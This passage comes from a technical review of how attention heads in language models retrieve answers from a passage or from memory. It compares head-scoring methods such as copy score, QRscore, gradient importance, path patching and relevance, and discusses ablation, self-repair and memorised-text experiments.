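Neither score can identify what information a head takes from a token, and nor can an attention weight. If an earlier head has moved information about "firefighter" to the end of the question, a later head that reads it there would get a high task score for delivering the passage's answer. The task score is therefore weaker evidence about a head's role than the retrieval score, because the answer's own tokens are the original source of the copied word.

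### Where the heads are

In all three models, the in-context heads form a band in the middle layers, and the parametric heads lie mostly before and after it. In Llama, the task score summed over each layer's heads rises through the early layers and peaks in the middle, while the retrieval score peaks later. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that early parametric heads add what the model knows about the subject, middle heads combine this with the question and the passage, and late heads extract the answer. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't show that one group passes information to the next.

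*AttnComp* (2025) offers some independent support for the middle band. It measured only attention weights, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B and an earlier version of Mistral, and found middle-layer heads that attended noticeably more to relevant evidence than to the rest of the text. It had no closed-book comparison, so it provides no evidence about where the parametric heads are.

Kahardipraja and colleagues speculate that the middle band may be common to many transformers, but three models of similar size and design are a small sample for that claim. The relevance assigned to the early parametric heads has passed through the most attention steps, so the results for these heads depend most on the rules that You and colleagues dispute.

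According to Kahardipraja and colleagues' conference slides, the top in-context heads are mainly task heads and retrieval heads. But the 40 task heads and 40 retrieval heads can make up at most 80 of Llama's 100 in-context heads, so at least 20 have some other role or fall just below the cutoff for those two groups. Some task heads in Mistral and Gemma rank as parametric, but small differences in prompt length or logit could have decided whether their scores were positive or negative, so a negative score doesn't show that such a head stores facts.

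### What the difference score mixes together

The two halves of the difference score differ in both the prompt and the target answer. Suppose a head raises the logit of "Germany" by 5 and that of "Taiwan" by 2 on every prompt, with or without a passage, simply because Germany is the more common answer to questions about wars. Its difference score would be 2 − 5 = −3, and it would look parametric without responding to the change of setting at all. Adding and subtracting one extra term separates the two effects:

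$$\mathcal{D} = \underbrace{\mathcal{R}_{\text{open}}(y_{\text{cf}}) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{open}}(y_{\text{true}})}_{\text{change of answer}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{R}_{\text{open}}(y_{\text{true}}) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{closed}}(y_{\text{true}})}_{\text{change of prompt}}$$

The extra term is the head's relevance for "Germany" on the prompt whose passage names Taiwan. Computing it requires one more backward pass per prompt. Using the true passage would also keep the target answer fixed, but it would again be unclear whether "Germany" came from memory or from the passage.

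The two averages may also cover different questions, because the closed-book average includes only questions the model answers correctly. These problems affect the labels "in-context" and "parametric", and therefore the layer map, but not the order of the task and retrieval peaks, because those scores use the same prompts and target answer.

Kahardipraja and colleagues drop negative relevance "without loss of generality" and add that this separates the two kinds of head more clearly. But dropping it does lose information, because a head that suppresses "firefighter" gets a score of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. The code also drops negative values before summing, so a head with +5 in one part of its output and −5 in another scores 5, although its net contribution is zero. That is higher than the score of a head with +3 and no negative part. Choosing the scoring method that separates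 the groups more clearly also makes that separation weaker evidence that the groups are distinct.

Keeping the negative values would still leave out heads that help an answer by lowering its rival. Relevance is computed from a single logit, so a head that lowers the logit for "boxer" without raising the one for "firefighter" gets no credit for the outcome. Starting from the difference between the two logits, which Yu and colleagues used for their direct terms, would include that head. Conclusions about which heads support an answer are therefore more reliable than those about how the model settles a conflict, where suppression may matter as much as support.

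The cut at 100 heads is the same for every model, but the difference score is continuous and its definition sets no cutoff. The scores of heads 99 and 101 may differ by less than the error in their averages. Computing the ranking on two random halves of the questions would show how many heads make the same list both times. Removing a whole list from the model would not confirm the label of the hundredth head, because a strong effect could come from the top 20.

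## Other ways to score heads, and how far the rankings agree

Relevance scores depend on disputed rules for dividing credit. Several groups use simpler scores, based on either where a head attends or how changing the head's output affects the answer. In published comparisons, two scores typically share between a quarter and two thirds of their top heads, so the choice of score affects which heads a researcher identifies.

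### Counting copied tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the copy score in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. It uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One such needle is a tip about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park. A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle at the moment the model generates the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

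$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues average this score over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths (1,000 to 50,000 tokens) and ten positions in the text. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualify, while 45% to 73% never copy anything.

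The score needs no gradients, only attention weights from ordinary runs, though some are very long. It also needs a needle that the model can't produce from memory. Its main weakness is that a head gets credit only when the model outputs the exact token the head attends to most. If the passage mentions only a job "putting out fires" and the model answers "firefighter", every head scores zero.

### Counting attention to the relevant text

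Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, drop the requirement that a head copy anything. Their score, QRscore, is the attention that runs from the question to the relevant documents:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \; \sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{i,j}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant documents, and $A^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The heads with the highest scores are called QRHeads. The researcher has to know which documents are relevant, but not the answer. The model doesn't have to generate an answer either, so a single forward pass per prompt scores every head. Zhang and colleagues used just 70 questions about long chat histories for one set of experiments and 128 from Natural Questions for another.

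A third score measures attention from the generated answer instead. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They scored each head by adding up the attention from each answer token to that document, then averaging over the answer tokens. They call the top heads "contextual heads", which are not the same as Jin and colleagues' context heads or Kahardipraja and colleagues' in-context heads. The highest-scoring head put only 21% of its attention on the relevant document and 52% on the other 19 combined. Its share on the relevant document was 29% when the model answered correctly and 11% when the other documents led the model to a wrong answer.

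### One answer, two rankings

Suppose the question about Tyson is seven tokens long and the model answers with one token, "firefighter". When the model generates the answer, head A puts a weight of 0.4 on "firefighter" in the passage and less on every other token. When the model processes the question, head A puts only 0.02 of each question token's attention on the passage. Head A therefore has a copy score of 1 and a QRscore of 0.02.

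Head B puts 0.7 of the attention from each of the tokens "worked" and "as" on the passage, and 0.14 of the attention from each of the other five, so its QRscore is (2 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.14) / 7 = 0.3. When the model generates the answer, head B puts 0.3 of its attention on "firefighter" but 0.5 on the first token of the prompt, so its copy score is 0. The two scores therefore rank the two heads in opposite orders.

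Head B may well matter more than its copy score suggests, because it could bring information from the passage into the question for later heads to use. Head A may matter less, since its value vector at "firefighter" could be close to zero or lower that word's logit. Some heads do attend to a token and suppress it, and the model still generates the token if other heads outweigh them. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each head's direct contribution to the answer's logit. It argues that attention-based scores miss heads that transform what they read instead of copying it, which would include a head that turns "putting out fires" into "firefighter".

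### Gradient importance

None of the attention scores can find heads that recall "boxer" from memory, because the prompt contains no such word to attend to. Jin and colleagues wanted to find both kinds of head in the same conflict, and they began with gradients. For a target answer $y$, the importance of head $h$ is

$$I^h(y) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\, \mathbf{z}^h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y)}{\partial \mathbf{z}^h} \,\right|$$

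where $\mathbf{z}^h$ is the head output, $\mathcal{L}(y)$ is the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of $y$), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. The product inside the bars estimates how much the loss would change if the head output went to zero. Take the prompt "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about France's capital. On prompts that the model answers from memory, a head's memory score is its importance for "Paris" minus its importance for "Rome". On prompts that it answers from the context, the context score is the reverse. Jin and colleagues call the top 5% of heads in each ranking memory heads and context heads. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, that makes 60 of each.

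Gradients take little compute, since one forward pass and a backward pass for each of the two answers are enough to score every head. But the absolute value discards the sign, and subtracting one answer's importance from the other's doesn't always recover it. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Rome" 0.4. A head that adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" has an importance of 0.4 for "Paris" and 0.6 for "Rome", so its memory score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A head that adds 1 to the logit of "Rome" has the same two importances and the same memory score, although it favors the opposite answer. The score separates such heads only when other words take up some of the probability. For example, if "Paris" has 0.4 and "Rome" 0.2, the two heads score 0.2 and −0.6.

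The gradient-based ranking held up to some extent when Jin and colleagues checked it with the logit lens, which multiplies each head's contribution by the model's output matrix to see which word scores highest. Memory heads produced the remembered answer far more often than context heads did, and context heads produced the answer in the passage. Jin and colleagues still replaced the gradient score with another method, because a gradient can mix a head's own effect with the influence of other heads.

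### Path patching in three runs

Path patching replaces one head's output with its value from another prompt, while the other heads stay fixed. To find context heads, Jin and colleagues take prompts that the model answers with the passage's city, here "Rome", and run the model three times:

1. They run "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" and record the output of every head.
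2. They replace "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs again. No head can now pick up "Rome" from the passage.
3. They return to the original prompt and give every head its output from the first run, except for the head under test, which gets its output from the second.

The score is how much the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" shrinks, averaged over all such prompts:

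$$S_c^h = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{run 1}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{run 3}}$$

Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3 in the first run, and these become 0.4 and 0.45 in the third. The head's score is then 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35. A negative score would mean that the head had been lowering the probability of "Rome" relative to that of "Paris".

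Memory heads are scored on prompts that the model answers with "Paris". The second run keeps "Rome" but replaces "France" with the placeholder in both the statement and the question, which removes the name the head would need to recall "Paris". The score is how much the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks.

The third run must be repeated for every head, for a total of 1,202 runs per prompt in GPT-2 XL. But the result comes from an actual change to the computation and keeps its sign. Jin and colleagues found that pruning heads by this ranking usually steered a model's answers more effectively than pruning by gradients.

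With the other heads frozen, a head's new output can affect the answer directly or through MLP layers, which Jin and colleagues don't freeze, but it can't change what later heads do. If an early head only helps a later head find "Rome", replacing its output will change the answer very little. AttnLRP would still assign that early head some relevance, so a task head can rank high by relevance and low by path patching without either score being wrong. The placeholder could also disturb a head simply because it is an odd word in that sentence. Replacing "Rome" with another city would make the prompt more natural and test more narrowly whether the head carries "Rome" in particular.

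Memory heads and parametric heads are also defined using different prompts. A memory head supports "Paris" while "Rome" is in the prompt, whereas a parametric head contributes to closed-book answers, with no competing passage. A head that helps recall a fact only when no passage contradicts it would be parametric but not a memory head.

### How many heads the lists share

The table compares lists of equal length from the same model. The last column gives the number of heads that two random lists would share on average.

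| Lists compared | Model | Shared heads | By chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy score and QRscore, top 32 (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 1 |
| Copy score and QRscore, top 64 (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4 |
| Copy score and contextual score, top 20 (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5 | 0.6 |
| QRscore on separate sets of 128 questions, top 64 (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51–53 | 4 |

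All the lists overlap far more than expected by chance, so the scores measure something in common. But the last row shows that sampling error can't explain most of the disagreement. QRscore selects about 80% of the same heads when the questions change, while QRscore and the copy score share only half of their top 64. Zhu and colleagues also found that their contextual heads were mainly in the middle and late layers, while the heads with high copy scores were spread over many layers.

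The copy score and QRscore use different formulas and usually different data, with artificial needles for the copy score and realistic questions for QRscore. Zhang and colleagues separated these two factors by computing QRscore on the needle data. They then ranked documents by the attention of the top 16 heads and measured what share of the relevant ones came near the top. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recall on the chat-history questions was 70.7% with copy-score heads, 79.7% with QRscore on the same needles, and 83.2% with QRscore on chat-history data, so most of the gain came from the formula. In Llama, the gain was only about four points, split roughly equally between formula and data.

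This test favours QRscore, because QRscore selects heads that attend to relevant documents and the test then uses those heads to find relevant documents. Switching heads off gives better evidence for QRscore. Removing Llama's top 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing its top 32 copy-score heads lowered performance much less, even though the copy score comes from the needle test. In Qwen, the gap was clear with 16 heads removed and narrower with 32.

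### Is there a fixed list at all?

All these rankings average over many prompts, which can hide heads that matter only occasionally. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore computed the copy score separately for each generated token, so a head scores either 1 or 0 at each step. Their needle was a random string of characters, which no model could have memorised.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. The active heads also changed quickly. Lin and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity between one token's active heads and the next's was 0.28 in Llama and at most 0.51 in the other four models. The similarity between the active heads and a fixed list of the top 20 by average score was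 0.35 in Llama and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across all five models.

Jaccard similarity is low whenever two sets differ in size, which weakens Lin and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed list misses much of what happens. Even if all 13 active heads were among the top 20, the similarity would be only 13/20 = 0.65. A value of 0.35 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 were on the list. When they extended the list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12. That is close to the highest possible value, 13/100 = 0.13, so the list must have contained about 12 of the 13, although they take the drop as further evidence that even a long list leaves most active heads out. The numbers fit a fairly stable pool of about 100 heads, with different heads active on different tokens and a long tail of heads that copy only rarely.

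The experiments with removed heads are also less clear than they look. Switching off the heads active at each step damaged Llama's answers much more than switching off the same average number from the fixed list. But Lin and colleagues chose the active heads by first running the step and checking which heads attended to the token the model generated, which gave these heads an advantage over the fixed list.

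They also tried a practical application with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. They scored each head by its share of attention on the supporting facts and trained a small network to predict the best five heads at each step. They then limited the model to the text around the tokens these heads attended to most. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.56 when the heads were chosen at each step and 0.51 with five fixed heads. Compared with fixed heads, three other models gained less than two points, and Llama-3.2-3B scored four points lower.

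Wu and colleagues had already found that, in a version of Llama-2-7B extended to handle 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every context tested, while weaker heads became active only in some contexts. The copy scores of a base model and of its fine-tuned or extended versions had a correlation above 0.8, so further training largely preserves which heads copy. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1. It could be this low even if the families work the same way, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, and head 7 in one model need not match head 7 in another.

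### Comparing model families

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared model families by their number of retrieval heads. Nearly all current open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors, some quickly and some slowly. A setting called the base controls the slow rotations, and developers raise it so that a model can handle longer texts. Bayram tested whether a higher base leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads.

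All four models received the same needle tests, with random five-character codes in texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The detector, which was simpler than the copy score, counted how often, just before the answer, a head's largest attention weight fell anywhere on the needle. The threshold was again 0.1.

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
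| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The number of heads didn't fall as the base rose. OLMo-2 has nearly twice as many as Llama-3.1 with the same base, so something else must affect the count. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, and four models are too few to tell which factor matters. The count also varied within OLMo-2. It ranged from 81 to 95 depending on the text lengths, and checkpoints from late in the first stage of its training had between 300 and 449 such heads.

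Switching off the 87 heads in OLMo-2 lowered its accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 0%, and switching off 58 heads in Qwen lowered its accuracy to 58%. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made no difference in either model, so the simple detector clearly finds heads that matter. Bayram also ranked heads by a stricter score, their attention from the correct answer's tokens back to the needle. The two lists shared about 64% of their heads in OLMo-2 and 36% in Qwen (Jaccard similarities of 0.47 and 0.22).

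This disagreement mattered most in a further experiment on Mistral-7B. Bayram set the slowly rotating parts of the query and key vectors to zero in half of the detected retrieval heads and, for comparison, in other heads from the same layers. With the simple detector, altering the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while altering the comparison heads lowered it by about 41. With the stricter score, altering the retrieval heads lowered accuracy to zero, and altering the comparison heads did not lower it at all. The simple detector had apparently left many of the important heads in the comparison group.

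In Qwen, the lists in this experiment shared only about a quarter of their heads, yet both interventions destroyed nearly all recall. A large effect therefore doesn't show that a list is the only correct one. These last results come from single runs by one researcher on one artificial task and need replication.

### Which score for which question

The copy score works well for finding which heads attend to a word as the model copies it, provided the model couldn't have known the word. It is easy to check by eye and can follow individual tokens through an answer. QRscore is more useful for finding the passage that a model treats as relevant, because it works when the answer paraphrases the passage and needs only a few labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues' score is closer to what happens while the model is answering, but it requires a generated answer and can't distinguish the answer's own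 tokens from the rest of the document.

None of these three can show which heads favour memory over the passage. Path patching is the best option for this because it tests how each head affects the model's choice between the two answers. It is practical for short prompts and a moderate number of heads, and it works best for heads that affect the answer directly. Relevance is better suited to long passages and to heads that act through other heads, and it takes little enough compute for a first search of the whole network. A gradient score takes about as little compute, but it can get the sign of a head's effect wrong, so it is a poor choice for deciding whether a head favours memory or the passage.

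It would be sensible to use relevance to reduce the 1,024 heads of a model like Llama-3.1-8B to perhaps 100, and then apply path patching to those. That would take 102 runs per prompt instead of 1,026. If a head ranks high by relevance but low by path patching, the researcher could test directly whether it acts through later heads by unfreezing them and checking whether the effect appears.

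## Removing heads to see which answers fail

To test whether heads are necessary for an answer, researchers use ablation, which here means setting the head output to zero and running the model again. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of BERT one at a time and found that most of them made little difference. A more informative test removes a whole group of heads, starting from the top of a ranking. Kahardipraja and colleagues do this in five steps:

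1. They rank the heads on NQ-Swap by their difference scores.
2. They switch off the top in-context heads or the top parametric heads. They do this after the softmax, so that the head adds nothing to the residual stream.
3. They ask the questions again, open-book and closed-book, and measure recall.
4. They repeat the test with random heads and with heads that have high copy scores.
5. They repeat it on TriviaQA with the same lists, without ranking the heads again.

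### How much Llama loses

The main test removes in-context heads on open-book prompts and parametric heads on closed-book prompts. Removing 20 heads, about 2% of Llama's total, lowers performance by 13.86% to 63.84%, depending on the prompts and the dataset. Removing 100 lowers it by 44.26% to 68.66%. Removing random heads has little effect. The trends are similar for Mistral and Gemma, and when answers are scored by exact match or BERT matching.

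Kahardipraja and colleagues don't state whether these percentages are relative drops or percentage points, and their baselines fit either reading. The two readings give very different results for Llama, whose closed-book recall on NQ-Swap starts at 51.64%. If the drops are in points, removing 100 parametric heads leaves recall at 7.4% or less, so the model loses nearly all of its recall. If they are relative, recall stays between 16% and 29%, and the model can still produce a good number of facts from memory.

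The ranges also give a rough idea of how quickly the loss grows as more heads are removed. The setting that lost 63.84% with 20 heads removed can't have lost more than 68.66% with 100 removed, so the next 80 heads added less than 5 percentage points. In the setting that lost only 13.86% with 20 removed, the loss grew to at least 44.26%, so heads further down the list mattered there.

Removing 20 in-context heads does about as much damage as removing 100 heads with high copy scores. Kahardipraja and colleagues conclude that relevance is better than attention for finding heads that contribute to the answer. That seems right, but the copy score may still be good at finding heads that copy. The in-context list also includes heads that read the question, and if removing them stops the model from interpreting the question, it will miss the answer even with its copying heads intact.

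The lists of heads from NQ-Swap also work on TriviaQA, so they don't depend on one set of questions. But both datasets consist of short factual questions, so this test doesn't show whether the same heads matter when a model summarises a passage or compares two.

### The cross-tests

Kahardipraja and colleagues also removed each group of heads in the setting where it should not be needed:

| Heads removed | Open-book answers | Closed-book answers |
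| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context | Large drop | Smaller but noticeable drop |
| Parametric | Little change, and a slight rise with counterfactual passages | Large drop |

Removing in-context heads also affects closed-book answers, so reading and remembering are not independent systems. The most likely reason is that the model has to interpret the question in both settings. Before it can recall "boxer", it has to identify that the question is about Tyson's job, and many in-context heads are task heads, which do this. The results fit a design in which one set of heads processes the question in either case, while other heads retrieve the answer from the passage or from memory.

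If this explanation is right, removing only retrieval heads should spare closed-book answers, and removing only task heads should damage both closed-book and open-book answers. Kahardipraja and colleagues removed the in-context heads without separating these two types. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* comes closer to testing the first prediction. Replacing the outputs of 50 retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B with their averages reduced the model's score on a retrieval benchmark from 0.401 to 0, while recall from memory stayed at its baseline.

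Removing the in-context heads might also harm answers just because these heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Llama has 32 heads per layer, so 100 heads equal about three full layers, and removing that many from one part of the network might harm any task. A random list of 100 takes only about three heads from each layer, so the random baseline doesn't rule out this explanation.

The slight rise in recall with counterfactual passages makes sense if parametric heads support "boxer" against "firefighter". Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that removing these heads forces the model to rely more on the passage. But the rise closes little of the 19-point gap between true and counterfactual passages, so the parametric heads probably aren't the gap's main cause.

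### Zero is a value too

Setting a head output to zero sounds like taking the head away, but later layers still receive a number, and it may be one they never encountered in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates what a head does on every prompt from what it does on a particular one:

$$\mathbf{z}^h(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu}^h + \boldsymbol{\delta}^h(x)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}^h$ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}^h(x)$ is the difference between its output on prompt $x$ and that average. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with $\boldsymbol{\mu}^h$, so it removes only $\boldsymbol{\delta}^h(x)$.

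*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every prompt. This constant carries no information about the question, but later layers were trained with it present, so zeroing the head can severely damage the model's performance. A researcher who saw only the drop in recall might wrongly conclude that the head stores facts.

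A third option, resample ablation, replaces the head output with its value on another prompt. The three methods differ as follows:

| Ablation | Replacement | What the model loses | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the head adds | Later layers receive an unfamiliar input |
| Mean | The head's average over reference prompts | What varies between those prompts | The average may not resemble any real output |
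| Resample | The head's output on another prompt | What differs between the two prompts | The other prompt's content may interfere |

As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the reference prompts. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment tests. Averaging over all kinds of questions preserves the information that there is a question to answer, but removes the information that it is about Tyson's job. Averaging over questions about people's jobs also preserves the relation and removes mainly the name. Resampling can add information as well as remove it, since a replacement from a prompt about a dentist might push the model towards "dentist".

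Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. Suppose a neuron that helps with the verdict has an activation of $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Replacing the first activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

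A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If a neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, replacing either value with the average, 4, gives the intended dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which pushes it well beyond its value for "false". On the false statement, zero gives a dose of +4, which makes the neuron's signal four times stronger instead of removing it. A head's output has many numbers instead of one, but zeroing it can have the same effect along any direction in it.

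The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between random subsets of the questions. The choice mattered more in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which tried to remove everything a task doesn't need and had to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain good performance. Kahardipraja and colleagues used only zero ablation to remove 100 heads from Llama, which falls somewhere between those two cases, so their test is worth repeating with mean ablation.

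### When other parts make up for the loss

Ablation can also understate what a head does. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Something later in the network has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

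Researchers first noticed self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed part, in GPT-2 Small. They tested it on sentences that the model has to complete by choosing between two names. When they removed the heads that copy the name, "backup" heads in later layers did more of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found something similar in factual recall, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads on ordinary text in several model families and found self-repair in many of the later layers. It was rarely complete and varied a lot from token to token, and was sometimes so strong that the model did better without the head.

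Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, and the last normalisation step then scales up everything that remains. If the correct logit is 10 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the change after removing the head above is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$$

and not −0.5. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this step makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation can have an especially strong influence on the size of the stream, which is one reason they advise against it. The last step scales all logits equally, however, so it can't change which word comes first. Kahardipraja and colleagues always let the model pick the top word, and their recall figures are safe from this particular problem, though the normalisation steps inside the network can still affect them.

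Another part comes from components that normally counteract the head. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though no other component makes up for the loss. A few neurons in an MLP layer often account for much of this effect, and they differ between prompts.

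Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They varied the dose applied to the one or two neurons that contributed most to the true-or-false verdict, and measured how the contribution of each later component changed. Within the normal range of activations, the contributions of 68 of the 81 components rose or fell in a straight line as the dose increased. Of these 68 components, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. They take this as evidence that the opposition already exists in the intact model and is not triggered by the damage.

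Rushing and Nanda thought compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation, and results from one verdict task and the GPT-2 name task are not enough to show whether they were right. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but their main intervention replaced a neuron's value with its partner's, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

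In the cross-tests, a small drop is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. If removing parametric heads barely changes the answers to questions with a true passage, the heads may not have been involved, or the model may have copied from the passage what it would otherwise have recalled from memory. Removing many heads at once prevents them from compensating for one another, but a backup head that does little in the intact model will have a low relevance score and so will not be among those removed.

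### Is the damage specific?

When recall of "firefighter" drops, the model may have gone back to "boxer", answered "dentist", or stopped producing sensible text. Recall, exact match and BERT matching score these outcomes much the same. The most useful addition to the open-book test would be to count passage answers, remembered answers and all other outputs before and after removing the heads. If in-context heads mainly carry information from the passage, the model should replace most of the lost passage answers with remembered ones, at least on questions it can answer closed-book.

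Other controls help to separate a specific effect from general damage:

- **Random heads from the same layers.** *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) removed random heads from chosen layers as well as from the whole network. Using this control on the middle layers would test whether the closed-book drop in Llama comes from the in-context heads or just from their location.
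- **A different replacement.** The same paper also replaced each head output with that of another, randomly chosen head. An effect that appears with zeros but disappears with averages or borrowed outputs probably comes from the zeros.
- **Unrelated tasks.** Removing the five GSM8K heads lowered performance on general tasks by only 1%, as *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports. Removing five random heads changed the average score on eight tasks by no more than 6%. For in-context heads, a suitable test would be arithmetic or grammar without a passage, since almost any question-answering task needs the heads that read questions.
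- **Fixed attention.** *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) first recorded every attention weight in an intact run, then removed heads while keeping those weights in place. If the damage disappears under this condition, the removed heads were mainly helping later heads attend to the right tokens. In that study, the two methods gave similar results.

### Removing heads and losing memorised text

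*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) shows how misleading a large drop can be without a good control. The study looked at passages that a model had memorised from its training data. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, reproduced an equal number of the following tokens without error.

The researchers searched for heads that ordinary text prediction doesn't need. An optimiser learned an on-off switch for every head, with a penalty for each head left on and for any increase in prediction error. They ran the search once on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The two searches chose different heads, and removing either set cut verbatim recall by 44% to 94%, depending on the model and the length of the sequence.

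These are the results for the WikiText heads and 32-token sequences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Condition | Sequences reproduced | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 of 1,200 | Intact | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| | 729 | Chosen heads | 473 | 9.16 |
| | 729 | Random heads | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0 of 1,024 | Intact | 20,000 | 7.56 |
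| | 396 | Chosen heads | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| | 396 | Random heads | 4,326 | 18.30 |

Random removal suppressed memorised text about as well as the careful search did. The chosen heads were special only because the model could predict ordinary text without them. Anyone who looked only at the number of sequences would have concluded that almost any large set of heads "stores" the memorised text. (The random counts for GPT-2 XL need checking. They are identical in the WikiText and LAMBADA experiments, although the second removed 558 heads instead of 729.)

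Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism rather than confined to a few heads. Their results are evidence against a small, unique set of memory heads, but weaker evidence than the phrase "different head sets" suggests. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so sets of 729 and 558 must share at least 87, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 339.

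Verbatim recall is also fragile because small losses per token compound. If removing heads left the model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, it would complete only 0.95³² = 19% of 32-token sequences. Compounding can't fully explain the results, since GPT-2 XL still recalled a larger share of the 50-token sequences than of the 16-token ones, perhaps because the longer sequences also came with longer prompts. There is also some evidence that removing heads affects memorised text more than other text. In GPT-2 XL, the average gap between the top two logits fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

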